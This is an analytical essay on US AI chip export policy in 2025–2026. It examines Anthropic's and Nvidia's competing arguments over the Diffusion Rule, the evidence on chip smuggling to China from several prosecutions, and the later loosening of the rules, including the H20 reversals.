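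The argument also depends on scarcity. Anthropic wrote that there were too few chips and too little electrical equipment to build at home and abroad at once, and that American developers could not get all the chips they wanted. If that was right, a chip that a Malaysian company could not buy would go to an American one instead, and Nvidia would lose little revenue in the short run. Foreign governments that wanted large-scale computing power would have to invest in American data centres. Anthropic presented this as a benefit, though those governments might have disagreed.

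Anthropic asked the administration to keep the rule and its deadlines in place while officials revised it. It claimed that Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips before the rule took effect and would buy more if it was delayed. But its figures were for orders placed before an earlier restriction, which the government imposed on the H20 in April. Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, after receiving 1 million the year before.

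Those purchases were legal. But a Chinese company that wanted H100s before 15 May already needed a licence it would almost certainly not get, so it had to go through third countries. The H20 orders show that Chinese companies buy heavily when they expect a ban, but they don't show that those companies could get large numbers of banned chips.

### The three requests

Anthropic made three main requests, all of which it had raised in March. It asked BIS to let Tier 2 countries earn more chips. A country with secure data centres and effective controls on technology could move to a better tier, or get a larger allowance by signing an anti-smuggling agreement with Washington. Anthropic again asked that countries with a high risk of smuggling be required to sign such an agreement before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would also have to cover remote access from China, which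 Amodei had left out of his January essay.

The rule already allowed a government to double its country's allowance by giving security assurances, so Anthropic was asking to expand an existing provision. But Anthropic's limit of 50,000 counted chips, whereas the rule measured performance. By CSIS's conversion, 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s equal about 190,000 H100s in performance. Anthropic's limit would therefore have become looser with each generation of chips, while the rule's country cap became tighter.

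Anthropic's request most directly about smuggling concerned the exemption for small orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) limits each buyer to a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million per calendar year under the exemption. This is the limit of 1,700 H100s, or about $40 million, that Anthropic had objected to in March. BIS intended the exemption for quantities well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models.

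Many small orders can add up to a large one. To fill a data centre with 50,000 H100s, a smuggler would need

$$\frac{50{,}000}{1{,}700} \approx 29.4$$

or, in practice, 30 orders, at a total cost of about $1.2 billion. None of the orders would need a licence, and the country that received them could still import its full allowance of another 50,000 chips.

Anthropic's blog post of 30 April, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), warned that people could make "multiple purchases just under this limit". But the exemption's limit applied to everything a buyer received from all sellers in a year, so 30 full orders would take 30 buyers in one year, or ten buyers over the three years from 2025 to 2027.

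The rule also gave BIS some information about these orders. Sellers had to ship the chips directly to the company that would own them, not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of the export. Sellers also had to tell BIS about shipments of more than about 200 H100s.

These safeguards would have caught a company that exceeded the limit by mistake. They were weaker against a smuggler who could register 30 companies under different names and whose false certificates might reach BIS after the chips had left. Anthropic was right that a loophole existed, though it described it loosely.

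A lower limit would also have restricted legitimate buyers. CSIS calculated that the existing limit of 1,700 H100s was equivalent to only about 450 GB300s. A limit of 500 H100s would have allowed a buyer about 130, not enough to fill two of the 72-chip cabinets in which Nvidia sells them. Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off and wanted the End-User Review Committee, a government body that brings together four departments, to choose the new limit.

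Finally, Anthropic asked for more money, analysts and monitoring for BIS, but did not name a sum. The exemption for small orders made this important, because a notice that an unknown company has bought $40 million worth of chips is useful only if somebody at BIS has time to find out who owns the company.

Fortune (2025) had already reported in February that some officials in the administration wanted to lower the limit on small orders, and a Reuters story carried by the Taipei Times (2025) at the end of April gave 500 H100s as a possible new limit. But according to the same story, the administration might abolish the tiers and negotiate chip access with one government at a time.

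Anthropic also wanted agreements between governments, but mainly to prevent smuggling. The administration was at least as interested in trade. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in March that he wanted to include export controls in trade talks. Seven Republican senators had gone further and asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would drive buyers to cheap Chinese substitutes.

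### Baby bumps and lobsters

Part of Anthropic's comment covered smuggling. In a single sentence, less than 1 per cent of the text, Anthropic wrote that smugglers' creative methods included "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs alongside live lobsters". The sentence's two footnotes cite technology news stories from December 2022 and November 2023.

Anthropic also described much larger operations. It wrote that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries, helped by poor coordination between American regulators and law enforcement. It cited a prosecution in Singapore over $390 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips, which it linked to DeepSeek, and a report by the technology news site The Information about smuggling networks that regularly made deals worth more than $100 million.

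One of its examples was poor. A South Korean company had sent 53,000 banned chips to China for $12 million, or about $226 each, when an H100 cost more than $20,000.

BIS shared Anthropic's concern about shell companies, and had written in the rule that credible public reports identified Chinese companies using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. Anthropic argued for a worldwide licence requirement in almost the same words as a sentence in the rule.

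In the blog post, the company cut its account of smuggling to three sentences. It kept the examples involving baby bumps and lobsters but dropped the case names and footnotes. It covered the larger operations only by mentioning shell companies and "documented cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars worth of chips". This was a mistake, because every reader of the post would see Anthropic's weakest evidence, but few would open the document with the stronger evidence.

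### What Nvidia disputed

In reply, an Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American companies ought to compete by innovating, and dismissed as "tall tales" the idea that people were smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in baby bumps or with lobsters. The spokesperson added that China had half of the world's AI researchers, with capable experts in every part of the industry, and that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". CNBC's report appears in Newsio's *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling ‘tall tales’*.

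Nvidia rejected the stories about concealment but also changed them slightly. Anthropic had written about processors and GPUs, some of which are small enough to hide under clothing. "Large, heavy, and sensitive" better describes a complete AI server, which nobody had claimed was hidden that way. Nvidia's objection was still partly justified, because both stories involved parts for ordinary PCs, and a reader of the blog post would naturally have assumed that they were about AI chips.

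Nvidia's statement did not mention shell companies, the Singapore prosecution, the exemption for small orders or BIS's budget. Anthropic's reply focused on these omissions. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who did not mention lobsters again but referred to the "well-documented issue of shell companies, smuggling, and other illegal loopholes". The spokesperson also said that national security was bigger than any single company's interest.

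Two weeks later Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, addressed the wider issue. *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reported on 17 May that he denied there was any evidence of diversion. His denial went much further than the 1 May statement and was harder to defend, because the Singapore case had been public since March and was at least some evidence, although prosecutors had yet to prove it.

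Nvidia's remark about Chinese researchers was consistent with Anthropic's earlier argument that China had plenty of talent. If so, a shortage of chips is one of the few things that could hold China back. But Nvidia denied that the United States should rely on such a shortage.

The remark about regulators was more hostile. Nolan took it as an accusation that Anthropic was trying to manipulate them, and the remark is hard to read any other way. Nvidia was in effect accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules for its own benefit, and it offered no evidence. Nvidia was also trying to influence the same regulators, and Huang was in Washington that week to ask for changes to the same rule.

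### Nvidia's case for competing

Huang spoke to reporters on 30 April at the Hill and Valley Forum, a meeting of technology executives and legislators. "We need to accelerate the diffusion of American AI technology around the world," he said (King and Hordern, 2025, *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*). He argued that the world had changed fundamentally since the Biden administration released its rule, and that the new policy had to reflect this. He first said that China was "not behind", and then that it was "right behind us" and very close.

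Huang also praised Huawei's computing and networking technology and its progress in recent years. Cove, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*, quoted him as calling the company "one of the most formidable technology companies in the world".

Huang had a commercial reason to describe Huawei as strong, since Nvidia had just announced a $5.5 billion charge because of the restriction on the H20. Anthropic's argument depended on Huawei being weak. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Huawei could be well behind and still be catching up.

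The next day Nvidia executives met behind closed doors with the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns U.S. AI hardware export rules could backfire* contains long extracts from Huang's written remarks to lawmakers, the best statement of the company's case. "America cannot lead by slowing down," he wrote. His main argument was about software. Six million developers build on Nvidia's platforms, and he warned that if they moved to a competitor's, it would be "almost impossible" to win them back.

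Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, which works only with its own chips. Huawei has an alternative called CANN. Moving a large program from one to the other can take hundreds of developers several months, according to Tom's Hardware, and users have complained that CANN is unstable and badly documented. These difficulties protect Nvidia as long as most developers use CUDA, but they would begin to protect Huawei if enough developers had to learn CANN because they could not buy American chips.

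Open-weight models could speed up this change. The Financial Express' *Nvidia raised concerns about Huawei's growing AI capabilities to US lawmakers* quoted a senior committee staff member who worried about a future Chinese model that worked especially well on Huawei's chips. Anyone could download it, and those who wanted to run it well would have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware. Nvidia's public account of the meeting was blander. In TweakTown's *NVIDIA says Huawei AI GPU demand will skyrocket*, a spokesperson said Huang had discussed AI as national infrastructure and the need to invest in American manufacturing.

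Nvidia had already argued in January that America wins "through innovation, competition and by sharing our technologies with the world". That argument is strongest for Tier 2 countries, whose companies could buy from Huawei and would have had a reason to do so once they reached the cap. It is weaker for China, which was building its own chip industry with or without Nvidia. Anthropic cited a forecast that China would invest $76 billion in its chip supply chain in 2025 and 2026, more than any other country.

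Huang also exaggerated when he wrote that the rule would force American chipmakers to retreat from the rest of the world. Nvidia could still have sold almost freely to 18 partner countries. In Tier 2 countries, it could have sold up to the caps, and more than that to companies BIS had approved.

The dispute reflected a disagreement about time horizons. Huang called AI a "long-term, infinite race". If he was right, a country should care most about keeping its customers and developers for decades, and should not give up markets to gain a year or two. Anthropic thought one moment, perhaps in 2027, would matter more than all the years after it. On that view, a year or two could be decisive, and Huawei's possible market share in 2035 was a minor concern. In their statements that week, neither company argued much about which view was correct.

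### How the press judged the exchange

Reporters paid most attention to Anthropic's claim that chips had been smuggled alongside live lobsters. CNBC called the dispute a "rare public clash" and noted that Anthropic relied heavily on Nvidia's hardware to train its models. TechPowerUp (2025), a hardware news site, called Anthropic's claims "fanciful".

Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters* pointed out that Chinese customs had documented both the lobster and baby bump methods, and that a modern graphics card is itself large, heavy and sensitive. It agreed with Nvidia, however, that the smugglers had carried small quantities of PC parts, not the servers used to train leading models. Wccftech, which Anthropic had cited as its source for the baby bump, wrote that the cases it had covered mostly involved consumer PC hardware.

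PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* criticised both companies. It called Nvidia's disbelief "a tad strange", since smugglers had tried these methods, but complained that Anthropic had given no evidence of relevant or current cases. The complaint was fair to Anthropic's blog post but not to its full comment, which cited the Singapore prosecution and a January 2025 report on smuggling networks.

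Several writers attributed the dispute to the companies' interests. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025) described two American companies with different priorities, with Anthropic wanting to restrict access to computing power and Nvidia wanting to protect its global business. Tom's Hardware added that Anthropic would naturally want a good supply of chips in the United States, with fewer competitors pushing up the price. Both explanations are plausible, but neither helps establish whether shell companies were buying chips for China.

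The most careful article was Combs's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate* in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, a Tier 2 country. Combs followed Anthropic's footnotes to their sources and found that both cases were somewhat dated and that the parts were far too weak for serious AI work, whereas one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems is about the size of a car.

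Combs also noticed, as other reporters did not, that Anthropic wanted to reward countries with "robust" data-centre security but did not define "robust" or name any country that would qualify. A source from another Tier 2 government told Combs that the caps could severely limit its plans for new data centres. The source said that the country was already one of the largest data-centre hubs in the world, and that when its officials raised this with the White House, "they had no idea about that".

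## What is known about chip smuggling to China

In its comment on the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic gave five footnoted examples of smuggling. Three did not involve AI chips, and Anthropic misdescribed a fourth. But it was right that smuggling was a serious problem. Later prosecutions produced much better evidence than was available in April 2025, including guilty pleas by two men who took part in schemes to send Nvidia's AI chips to China.

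### The five examples

In late 2022, Chinese customs officers at the crossing from Macau to the city of Zhuhai became suspicious of a woman who said she was five months pregnant, because her belly was too big for that and she walked too easily. Liu reported in *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* that she had taped 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones under a silicone belly. Judging by the photograph, the processors were Alder Lake models, general-purpose desktop chips that are of almost no use for training large AI models.

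On 28 April 2023, Hong Kong officers stopped a private car at the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau and found live lobsters in the boot. Hong Kong Customs (2023) listed about 280 kilograms of lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards", worth about HK$600,000 (US$76,500) in total. According to Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster*, "high-value" was an exaggeration, because the cards appeared to be Quadro K2200s, an entry-level model that Nvidia launched in 2014. A K2200 can do about 1.4 trillion operations per second, so all 70 together had roughly a tenth of the speed of one H100.

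Tom's Hardware also suggested tax as a likely motive, because Hong Kong has no sales tax and the mainland charges up to 13 per cent. The woman with the false belly probably had the same motive, since Macau has no such tax either. Anthropic had presented both cases as ways to "circumvent export controls", but the United States did not stop ordinary Chinese buyers from getting either product, so the smugglers were almost certainly avoiding Chinese taxes instead.

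The South Korean case involved export controls, but not those on AI chips. Korean customs accused two managers of an electronics distributor of sending 96,000 chips to China between August 2020 and August 2023, of which 53,000 needed a Korean export permit. Anthropic's source, Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, explains that these chips convert analogue signals to digital ones. Governments had restricted them since 2020 because they could be used in weapons of mass destruction.

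Even Anthropic's figure of $12 million was probably too high. A 2024 Korea Times article, *2 Koreans caught for suspected smuggling of US chips to China*, valued the 53,000 chips at 11.8 billion won. At the exchange rate in the article, that is about $8.8 million, or $167 a chip, compared with $226 a chip under Anthropic's figure.

The Singapore case is much more relevant, but Anthropic got an important part of it wrong. It wrote that Singaporean prosecutors had alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The prosecutors had told the court that the case involved $390 million of transactions, and they accused three men of lying to the American server makers Dell and Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) about where the servers would end up. The link to DeepSeek came from local media, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud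 case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025).

Officials knew very little at that point. In the *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, the minister says that the servers went to Malaysia and that he does not know for certain whether they went any further. He says only that they "may contain Nvidia chips", and he declines to speculate when a reporter asks about DeepSeek. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites US government and media reports of a separate allegation, which may well be true, that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

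The Singapore case has since grown, and by November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026), in The Straits Times, reports that the charges allege three executives of a group called Aperia falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. It also reports that one defendant, Alan Wei, allegedly used more than S$38 million of the proceeds to buy a house.

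CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reported that the fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, faces 41 charges over the dealings of two companies where he was a senior officer. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* adds that the two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia for a little over $100 million, or about $109,000 each. At the price CSIS used, the chips in a standard server with eight H100s are worth about $200,000, so many of the 917 probably had fewer or weaker chips. The case is good evidence that somebody lied to suppliers on a large scale, but it does not yet show how many AI chips were involved or whether they reached China.

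Anthropic's fifth example was The Information's report of smuggling deals worth more than $100 million. American prosecutors have since described operations of that size and larger.

### Cases in American courts

Prosecutors distinguish between the chips smugglers ordered and the chips they delivered. The difference is large in both of the main American cases, and headlines usually give the higher figure.

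| Defendants | Period | Ordered or attempted | Reached China, according to prosecutors | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | $160 million | About $50 million | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun | 2024 to 2025 | About $2.5 billion | At least $510 million | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is a fugitive |

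Hsu's conviction was the first in a US AI chip smuggling case. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors quoted in Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* estimated that $50 million worth arrived. The government also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who allegedly worked with the same Hong Kong logistics company. Agents had seized more than $30 million worth of equipment from warehouses in New Jersey.

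The second case is much bigger. Liaw was a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, Chang a sales manager in its Taiwan office and Sun an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that, at the three men's direction, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro, and that the conspirators sent many of them on to China. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), Supermicro stressed that it was not a defendant.

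The department says at least $510 million worth of diverted servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but it gives no figure for other periods. The scheme's total is therefore probably higher, but nobody has shown that it was $2.5 billion. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in 2026 that prosecutors had charged the men with "diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers", and several news reports made the same simplification.

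At an assumed $40,000 per chip, $510 million would pay for about 13,000 chips and $2.5 billion for about 62,000. The assumed price is higher than the roughly $25,000 that an H100 cost because newer chips cost more and the rest of the server adds to the price. The lower estimate, for a few weeks of smuggling, is about six times the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3, and the higher one, for a single network, exceeds DeepSeek's reported stock of 50,000.

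Sun's guilty plea makes the core of the allegation much more credible. He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not settle Liaw's guilt. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that Liaw's trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026, and that the servers went through a company in Thailand to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

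In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Singapore said in November that it was investigating Supermicro and had received only limited cooperation. Supermicro disputed this, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Authorities in California arrested the chief executive of another technology company in connection with $300 million worth of Nvidia servers.

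The allegations against Megaspeed, which bought more Nvidia chips than any other company in Southeast Asia, are at an earlier stage. The Justice Department is investigating it over suspected smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026, the Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* reported that prosecutors were also looking into entities linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whose relationship with Nvidia's chief executive had just caused a scandal. Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer. Such investigations can end without charges, so Megaspeed should not yet count as a proven case or add to the total.

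### From the shell buyer to China

American suppliers will not knowingly ship restricted chips to China without a licence, so smugglers need someone else to place the order. Hsu used Hao Global, a company he had founded in Texas in 2014 and left inactive for ten years. Covering Katy News reported that it operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), US attorney Nicholas Ganjei called Hao Global a shell company with almost no assets and said it had received more than $50 million by wire from companies and people tied to China.

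A shell company like this can attract suspicion if it orders too much. The alleged Supermicro scheme instead used an operating company in Southeast Asia, whose executives cooperated, and had help from inside the manufacturer. This may be why it could buy over 15 times as much.

Smugglers then lie about the end user. Suppliers ask their customers where the chips will go, and often require a written promise. Hsu acknowledged in writing that regulated products had to stay in the United States unless he had a licence. In Singapore, one defendant allegedly told Supermicro that a firm called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to other companies.

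The South Korean case did not involve AI chips, but it shows how smugglers can get around end-user checks. The Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs* explains that official distributors in Korea had to obtain a certificate from the final user and a pledge not to re-export. The smugglers persuaded a telecommunications equipment maker to order more chips than it needed, and diverted the surplus. Because the certificate came from a real manufacturer that used such chips, a distributor had little reason to doubt it.

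Smuggled chips can pass through several places on their way to China, and every leg before the last could look like ordinary trade. Hsu's first sale, $10.8 million worth of chips, went from North Carolina to Singapore in November 2024 and then to Hong Kong. The shipping papers described the chips as "Computer Servers". Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". In the Supermicro case, the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer in Southeast Asia, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

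A buyer of that size also has to expect inspections. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which describes the indictment as unusually detailed, reports that the conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive Supermicro's compliance staff during an audit in August 2025. Security cameras also allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial numbers before a later inspection by the Commerce Department.

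The trick could work because the inspectors were checking boxes and serial numbers. They would have discovered it by switching on a few machines. The supplier would also have discovered it if the chips had reported their location, which is the idea behind later proposals for chip tracking.

Brokers with clients in China allegedly told the Supermicro group how many servers to order and where in China to send them. Yuan is accused of recruiting people to inspect mislabelled chips for the Hong Kong logistics company, and of agreeing to tell the inspectors not to mention China.

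Hsu's customers wired the money, but the Korean distributor exported about $3,000 worth of components to Hong Kong and declared them to be worth $5.6 million, so that the payment for the smuggled chips would look like payment for a legal export.

Sales figures alone cannot reveal chip smuggling. Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, but only 1 per cent of Nvidia's chips physically came to the country, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Large companies often place orders through an office in Singapore for data centres elsewhere, so the gap does not prove smuggling. Investigators have to follow the servers themselves, and, as the Singaporean minister complained, no country can see what happens to them beyond its own borders.

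### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent time on restricted chips in a country such as Malaysia. It sends its data and programs over the internet and receives a trained model back. Anthropic, which wants the law changed, says that US export law "covers the sale of chips, not remote access to them". CSET, which has no stake in the change, had described the same gap in the 2023 rules.

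Large Chinese companies appear to depend on using restricted American chips in data centres outside China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, train their flagship models on such chips in Southeast Asia. Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company* describes how Nvidia's chief executive and its head of sales cultivated dozens of partners in Asia and California. This network set up data centres in places such as Malaysia that Alibaba and others could use remotely. Nvidia's executives could pursue the resulting sales openly, unlike in the smuggling cases.

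Anthropic groups smuggling and foreign data centres together as "illicit and evasive compute access", which blurs an important legal difference. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison for sending H100s to China, whereas a company that rents out the same chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer may have broken no American law. The distinction also makes enforcement harder, because a purchase of servers to rent out legally looks the same at the time as a purchase of servers to ship illegally to China later.

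The difference between smuggling chips into China and renting them abroad matters less for Amodei's argument, because a model trained in Malaysia is as capable as one trained in Shanghai. Rented chips do leave the US government with more control. It can change the law or put pressure on the host country, and the provider can then cut off the customer, which nobody can do with a server already in China. But this helps only if the government acts before the training is finished.

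### Were they tall tales?

Nvidia was right to mock the two stories about concealment, but it missed the best reason to do so, which was that the smugglers in them had no American export controls to evade. Its suggestion that AI hardware is too "large, heavy, and sensitive" to smuggle easily turned out to be wrong, because smugglers could ship servers as freight with false papers.

Nvidia spoke of "tall tales" on 1 May 2025, during the few weeks when, according to prosecutors, at least $510 million worth of servers containing its chips went to China. On 12 May an undercover agent watched workers relabel Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. On 17 May Huang was reported as saying there was no evidence of diversion. He was wrong, though Nvidia may not have known about any of this, since the American charges were still months away and the conspirators had allegedly deceived Supermicro's own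 compliance staff.

The large shipments alleged in those weeks also support Anthropic's warning about stockpiling before the Diffusion Rule's 15 May deadline. Anthropic had offered only weak evidence for that warning. Prosecutors have not explained why the shipments were so large then, but a rush to beat the deadline is a plausible reason.

### Could smuggling grow to billions?

Amodei thought in January 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of business but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. The public cases allow a rough test of this. The shipments that American prosecutors say reached China in the Hsu and Supermicro cases total about $560 million. The total rises to about $3.4 billion if it also includes everything else the defendants ordered or attempted, the New Jersey seizures, the California case and the whole Singapore case. The higher total assumes that every server was meant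 for China, and it may count some transactions twice. Neither total includes undiscovered smuggling.

Smuggling may well have passed $1 billion, but no public case comes close to $10 billion. A pace of $510 million in three weeks is equivalent to about $9 billion a year. There is no evidence that anyone kept up that pace, and the Supermicro network probably did not, since its orders totaled $2.5 billion over two years.

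The biggest network was caught, which arguably supports Amodei, but smugglers only need to hide a shipment until it arrives. The Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment, and the conspirators were still staging dummy servers in December 2025. An arrest in 2026 may deter other smugglers, but it does not recover the chips already delivered. Supermicro alone now sells about $40 billion worth of equipment a year, so even a buyer ordering a few billion dollars' worth can go unnoticed.

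Amodei's case was stronger for the quantity that mattered most to him, millions of chips. At $40,000 each, a million chips would cost $40 billion, or 16 times the Southeast Asian company's total purchases from Supermicro. Smugglers would need many such networks at once, each with a cooperative buyer, a supply of scarce chips and lax inspectors. A Chinese company that wanted chips on that scale would find it much easier to rent them.

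## Looser rules and divided companies, May to December 2025

The Trump administration undid the rules that Anthropic had defended in April, dropping the Diffusion Rule in May and agreeing in July to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Over the same months, the chief executives of Anthropic and Nvidia criticised each other publicly, and some of Nvidia's largest customers came to support a bill that Nvidia opposed.

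### The end of the Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia had made the first two complaints in January. BIS promised a replacement but set no date, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime.

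Anthropic had asked for a lower limit on the orders that a company in a country like Malaysia could place without a licence. The end of the rule removed the limit entirely, which was worse for Anthropic than if the rule had stayed unchanged. A seller still could not knowingly supply someone who would send the chips on to China, but a buyer who lied convincingly could order any number of them.

BIS also issued three pieces of guidance that day. It warned companies of the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend, and of the possible consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese models, and it explained how to protect supply chains against diversion. The supply-chain guidance can help an honest supplier recognise a suspicious customer, but it would probably not have stopped the alleged Supermicro scheme, in which people inside the supplier helped to deceive it.

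The Carnegie Endowment had argued the week before for a simpler version of the rule. Several of its proposals were close to Anthropic's, although Carnegie did not sell AI models. It wanted to give countries a clear way to earn a better tier and, for the same reason as Anthropic, to cut the limit on small orders from 1,700 H100s to about 300. It also wanted to loosen the rule by moving Israel, Switzerland and the remaining European Union members, including Poland, into the top tier and giving India a larger allowance.

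Carnegie warned that if Washington simply repealed the rule, smuggling through Southeast Asia would continue. According to prosecutors, the largest known shipments in the Supermicro case were passing through the region at the time. Carnegie also warned that negotiating with one government at a time could leave officials with dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, without the staff to handle them. The administration took that approach anyway and announced an AI deal with the United Arab Emirates the same month.

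### The H20 reversals

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 limits. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory speed or connection speed. The government's stated reason, which Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a regulatory filing, was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government placed the same requirement on the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. TrendForce, a market research firm, noted a report that the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large AI model, possibly in breach of American rules.

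Three months later the government changed its mind. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had "assured" it they would grant the licences, Fortune (2025) reported. Members of the administration gave several reasons:

- Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*, quoted him as wanting to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack".
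- David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called it a "deprecated chip" and wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei, according to Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*.
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip.
- Lutnick also linked the decision to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets, as Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025) reported. American manufacturers depend on China for these magnets.

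The first three reasons are consistent only if the H20 was too weak to add much to China's strength but good enough to compete with Huawei's chips. That is possible, but members of Congress from both parties doubted it. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese chipmakers could currently produce. The committee's Democrats (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025) pointed out that Bessent's claim undermined the reason for April's restriction, and concluded that the administration had misled Congress about its purpose either in April or in July.

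Whether Huawei had an equivalent depends on the measure. Anthropic's own figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C imply a TPP of about 12,500, more than five times the H20's 2,368, so on processing power alone Bessent was right and the committee was wrong. The H20's strengths were its fast memory, its compatibility with CUDA, and Nvidia's ability to supply a million or more a year. This comparison matters less if the fourth reason was the main one, because the administration was then trading away a security measure to get magnets, whatever the chip could do.

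In August President Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for allowing the exports, and that Huang had talked him down to 15. He described the money as a payment to the country, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). AMD agreed to the same share for the MI308, Fortune (2025) reported.

Paying 15 per cent of a chip's price to the US Treasury did not reduce the risk that the government had cited in April, that the chip could be used in a supercomputer. The payment was also legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 per cent but had not put it into a regulation, and that any such request might expose it to lawsuits. By then the company had received some licences but had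 not shipped any chips under them, according to a filing quoted by Capital Brief.

Chinese authorities then told technology companies to halt their orders for H20 chips, and some senior leaders found Lutnick's remark about addiction "insulting", according to a Financial Times report summarised by OODAloop. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. TrendForce reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition for the lack of large orders.

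Before the April restriction, Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. At that price, $50 million buys about 4,000 chips, or 0.3 per cent of the earlier orders. The government's 15 per cent share of that $50 million would have been $7.5 million.

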